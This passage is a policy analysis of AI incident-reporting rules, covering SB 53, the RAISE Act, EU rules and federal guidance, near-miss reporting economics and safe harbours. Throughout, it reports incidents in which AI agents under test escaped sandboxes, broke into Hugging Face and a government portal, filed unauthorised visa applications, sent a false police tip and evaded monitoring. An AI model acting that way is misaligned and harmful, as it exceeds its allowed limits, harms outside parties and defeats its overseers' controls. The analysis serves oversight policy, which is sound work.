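California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. These are a theft of model weights that causes death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers near misses, since it requires only that a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This rule is narrow because a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The law also excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

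New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both use essentially California's definition with a shorter deadline. The bill New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 was broader because it included models acting on their own initiative and critical failures of controls, if these gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

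In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force moved to require developers to disclose incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications to a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

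The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

A week later, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not the actions affect an outsider. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The contained sandbox escape is therefore an incident under this guidance, although it counts as a near miss in this report.

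| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm of the listed kinds | "Without undue delay" | No | Unclear for unreleased models |
| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | No | Unclear for unreleased models |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only deception that shows catastrophic risk | Yes, except tests designed to provoke deception |
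| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | As California | As California |
| White House statement | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Not specified | Yes, judging by the visa case |
| Federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | None (voluntary) | Yes | Yes |

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test, two of the binding regimes already in force gave different results. California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Their conclusion fits the law's definition, since nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest to covering the breach, but it requires evidence of a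 materially increased catastrophic risk. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed an earlier, stronger bill.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They doubt that the AI Act required a report, because the breach arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

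The duty to report depends mainly on whether breaking into a company's computers is itself a serious harm of the kind the act lists, or only a step towards one. If it is only a step, the duty depends on what the agents do once they are inside. An agent that deletes a database might trigger the duty, while an equally capable agent that only reads it might not.

The earlier warning signs, the port sweep and message board that staff found on 27 June, fell below every binding threshold, although reporting them could have helped most. Even if a rule had covered near misses, its deadline would have mattered. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the breach began, while California's 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. An early report would still have prevented the breach only if the regulator had read it and persuaded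 OpenAI to keep the tests on hold.

### The argument for mandatory near-miss reports

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory, including those from training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations when an event is serious enough, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, and rules on which data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they did and that the lessons reached the rest of the industry. Early reporters might receive some legal protection.

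The first argument for such a rule is that regulators who learn only from disasters will have few cases to study, each available only after serious harm has occurred. Near misses are more common, though how much more depends on the definition. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event, the same ratio Herbert Heinrich published in 1931 for serious industrial injuries. They also cite hospital studies in which 82% of safety events caused no injury and 18% caused a minor one, a ratio of less than five to one.

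Near misses must also have the same causes as the disasters that regulators want to prevent. The Hugging Face breach is evidence that they do, since the agents had used message boards and found forbidden routes to the internet weeks earlier. But judging by the NRC's figures, regulators can learn little about the largest risks from most near misses. A reporting rule would achieve very little if it brought in thousands of minor events but missed the two that matter.

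The next premise is that developers won't report enough voluntarily. The record is mixed. Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took almost two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Fischer and Presta report both delays. Nobody knows how many near misses developers have kept to themselves, so the share they disclose could be high or low.

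The brief also assumes that current law leaves a gap, which the California decision confirms. Its last assumption, that somebody would put the reports to good use, has the least support. Kara points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons, even for incidents that developers do report. People already learn little from serious incidents under such a system, so adding near misses would mostly produce a larger archive. The argument for reporting therefore depends on the proposals for investigation and follow-up.

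### Why a laboratory and a regulator choose different thresholds

A developer that cares about safety can still rationally decide not to report a near miss, because it bears only part of the damage that a report could prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a report revealing a serious flaw would avert $1 billion of damage, $50 million of which would have fallen on the developer, and that preparing and reviewing any report costs $20,000. Under the cost rule, a report is worthwhile for society as a whole if it has more than a 0.002% chance of revealing such a flaw, but a developer counting only its own losses would want a chance of at least 0.04%.

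If the laboratory also expects each report to cost it $2 million in lawsuits and bad publicity, its threshold rises to about 4%, 2,000 times the regulator's. Much of the $2 million would pass from the laboratory to other people, so the regulator has little reason to give it the same weight. A reporting law matters most for events between the two thresholds, which the public would want reported and the laboratory would rather keep private.

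A law that binds every developer also removes the disadvantage of being the only one to admit a failure. This may be one reason OpenAI changed its position. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company asked for a stronger version of a law it had opposed.

The regulator can also see patterns that no single company can. The NRC designed its programme to measure the risk from all operating plants together, not from each plant. Suppose five laboratories each normally have one near miss of a certain kind a month, and a flaw in software they all use raises the rate to two. By Lorden's approximation, with a mean time to false alarm of 200 months, a CUSUM at one laboratory would take about 14 months to detect the change. A regulator that pooled the five counts would detect it in less than three months.

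The regulator therefore has good reason to want reports of near misses that seem unimportant to the company sending them. A company may see little significance in one unexplained attempt to reach the internet, but the same kind of attempt at four companies in a month suggests a common cause.

### Too many reports

A near-miss rule is more likely to swamp regulators, as its critics worry, if laboratories must report every alert instead of only the precursors they recognise. In the running example, the laboratory recognises about 4.8 precursors a week, or 250 a year. Five such laboratories would send 1,250 reports a year, which a regulator with a few dozen staff could manage. If they had to report every alert at the stricter threshold, they would send about 51,000 a year, nearly all of them false alarms.

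Older systems handle much larger volumes with a hierarchy of checks, so volume alone doesn't make a reporting system unworkable. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency reviewed in detail about one potential signal for every 1,500 reports it received. NASA's confidential reporting system for US aviation receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and others. Its analysts read the reports but fully process only some of them.

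AI regulators would have a harder task than these comparisons suggest, because they lack the drug agencies' shared dictionary and decades of earlier reports. People or language models would have to read free-text accounts in which each company uses its own terms. *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report of a May meeting with more than 400 participants, was only the start of this work, and it lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among the subjects for future work.

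Penalties could increase the number of reports further. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If filing a report costs $5,000 and a missed report always brings the full fine, a cautious lawyer will recommend filing whenever there is more than a 0.5% chance that the law requires it. Of the reports right at that threshold, 199 in 200 would be unnecessary. Each would leave the regulator less time for the reports the law does require, just as false alerts take time from real ones inside a laboratory.

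### Looking less in order to report less

More seriously, a reporting duty could weaken monitoring. A developer only has to report what it knows about, so it can reduce its reports by investigating less.

In the running example, about 3% of investigations at the stricter threshold find a precursor, and each discovery averts $500,000 of damage. After subtracting the $500 cost of investigating, an average investigation is worth about $14,500. If the law makes the laboratory report every precursor it finds, and each report costs it $450,000 in legal exposure, that value falls to $1,000. If each report cost more than about $483,000, the laboratory would save money by not investigating at all. Its count of near misses would then fall to zero, which a regulator might mistake for an improvement in safety.

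Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be in AI, but the legal exposure is real. Hoefer notes that a candid report can show what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs.

Deadlines don't help either, because they usually begin when a company discovers the event, so a developer that rarely looks at its records can meet every one. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a 24-hour reporting limit would have saved at most a week or two out of more than two months.

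### Tiers, safe harbours, samples and counts

Regulators can reduce all three problems by asking for different amounts of information about different events. One workable scheme would be:

| Event | Example | What the laboratory sends |
|---|---|---|
| An agent affects somebody outside the laboratory | The breach at Hugging Face | An immediate notice to the victim and the regulator |
| An agent defeats a major control, and little else stands in its way | The compromised OpenAI service on 5 July | A report within 72 hours |
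| Several strong barriers remain | A blocked attempt to delete a database | A quarterly count, with full records on request |

Roughly 15% of nuclear reports pass the NRC's first screening. If the same share of near misses needed an individual report, the laboratory in the example would send about 38 a year instead of 250, and the other 212 would appear only in the counts. Somebody still has to define "little else stands in its way", and the scoring example shows how far experts could disagree. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that each organisation set its own severity scores, but they leave a common scale to future work.

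Safe harbours reduce the legal risk of reporting. In US aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. GovAI proposes a trial of similar protection for AI developers. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests a bond that developers pay in advance and gradually get back if they take part in good faith. The bond would reward reporting without excusing the conduct reported.

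The federal government may be moving in this direction. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Those limits wouldn't protect a company from private lawsuits, which it may fear more.

Aviation's reporting protection mainly covers individuals who made honest mistakes, whereas an AI developer is a company that may have saved money by leaving out a safeguard. If the safe harbour were too broad, the company could escape the consequences by reporting quickly. A sensible safe harbour would cover the contents of near-miss reports, but not harm to outsiders, deliberate concealment or failure to fix a known fault.

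It also helps to keep the people who learn from reports separate from those who punish. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both safety learning and accountability. The NRC's commissioners have insisted that their precursor programme stay independent of licensing.

Random sampling makes it riskier for a developer to hide events in the lowest tier. Each quarter, a regulator could choose 20 closed cases at random and ask for the full records. If the developer had wrongly closed 10% of its cases, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If it had wrongly closed 1%, the chance would be only 18%, so sampling is better at exposing widespread neglect than a single hidden case.

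But a sample of closed cases can't reveal events that the laboratory never investigated. To discourage the laboratory from cutting back on monitoring and investigation, the quarterly summary should also give the number of sessions, how many of them the monitors covered, how many investigations staff carried out, and what share of planted cases they caught. A fall in near misses would be reassuring if these figures held steady, but suspicious if investigations had fallen by half. The summary could go through an existing channel under SB 53, which requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

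Counts take little work to report and reveal little about any one customer or vulnerability, so companies have less reason to resist reporting them. They are also enough for the pooled CUSUM described above, provided all the companies define near misses the same way.

### Who should receive the report

The most urgent report is to the victim, who can change passwords and shut down systems. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems on its own, and the Australian government didn't hear about its portal for a month. The federal guidance lists coordinating with affected parties before notifying government and informing the public. A company can send this warning before regulators finish designing a severity scale.

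Other developers need the technical lessons from a near miss, since they may use the same software or run the same tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement whose parties include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. An agent's escape would qualify if it exposed a flaw in a sandbox, but this is less clear if the agent only misused access it already had. It is also unclear how much companies share under the agreement.

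An insurer could also collect reports. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and organise peer review of incidents. Developers would have a direct interest in their rivals' near misses because their own money would be at stake. But they would also have a reason to keep embarrassing findings within the group, so the insurer could supplement a regulator but not replace one.

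Some near misses have no developer to report them. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes one in which AI agents attacked the live website of the research group Epoch AI while an evaluation firm, Trajectory Labs, was testing them. The attack harmed nobody, and both organisations published accounts of it although no regulator required them to. A law that applies only to the developers of the largest models wouldn't cover a firm like Trajectory Labs.

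Models that anyone can download leave an even larger gap, because their developers can't see how people use them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration in which such models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The paper calls for independent incident reporting, in which users, researchers and victims could report directly. A regulator wouldn't know how many people use the model or how many incidents go unreported, so it would have to treat these reports as drug agencies treat theirs.
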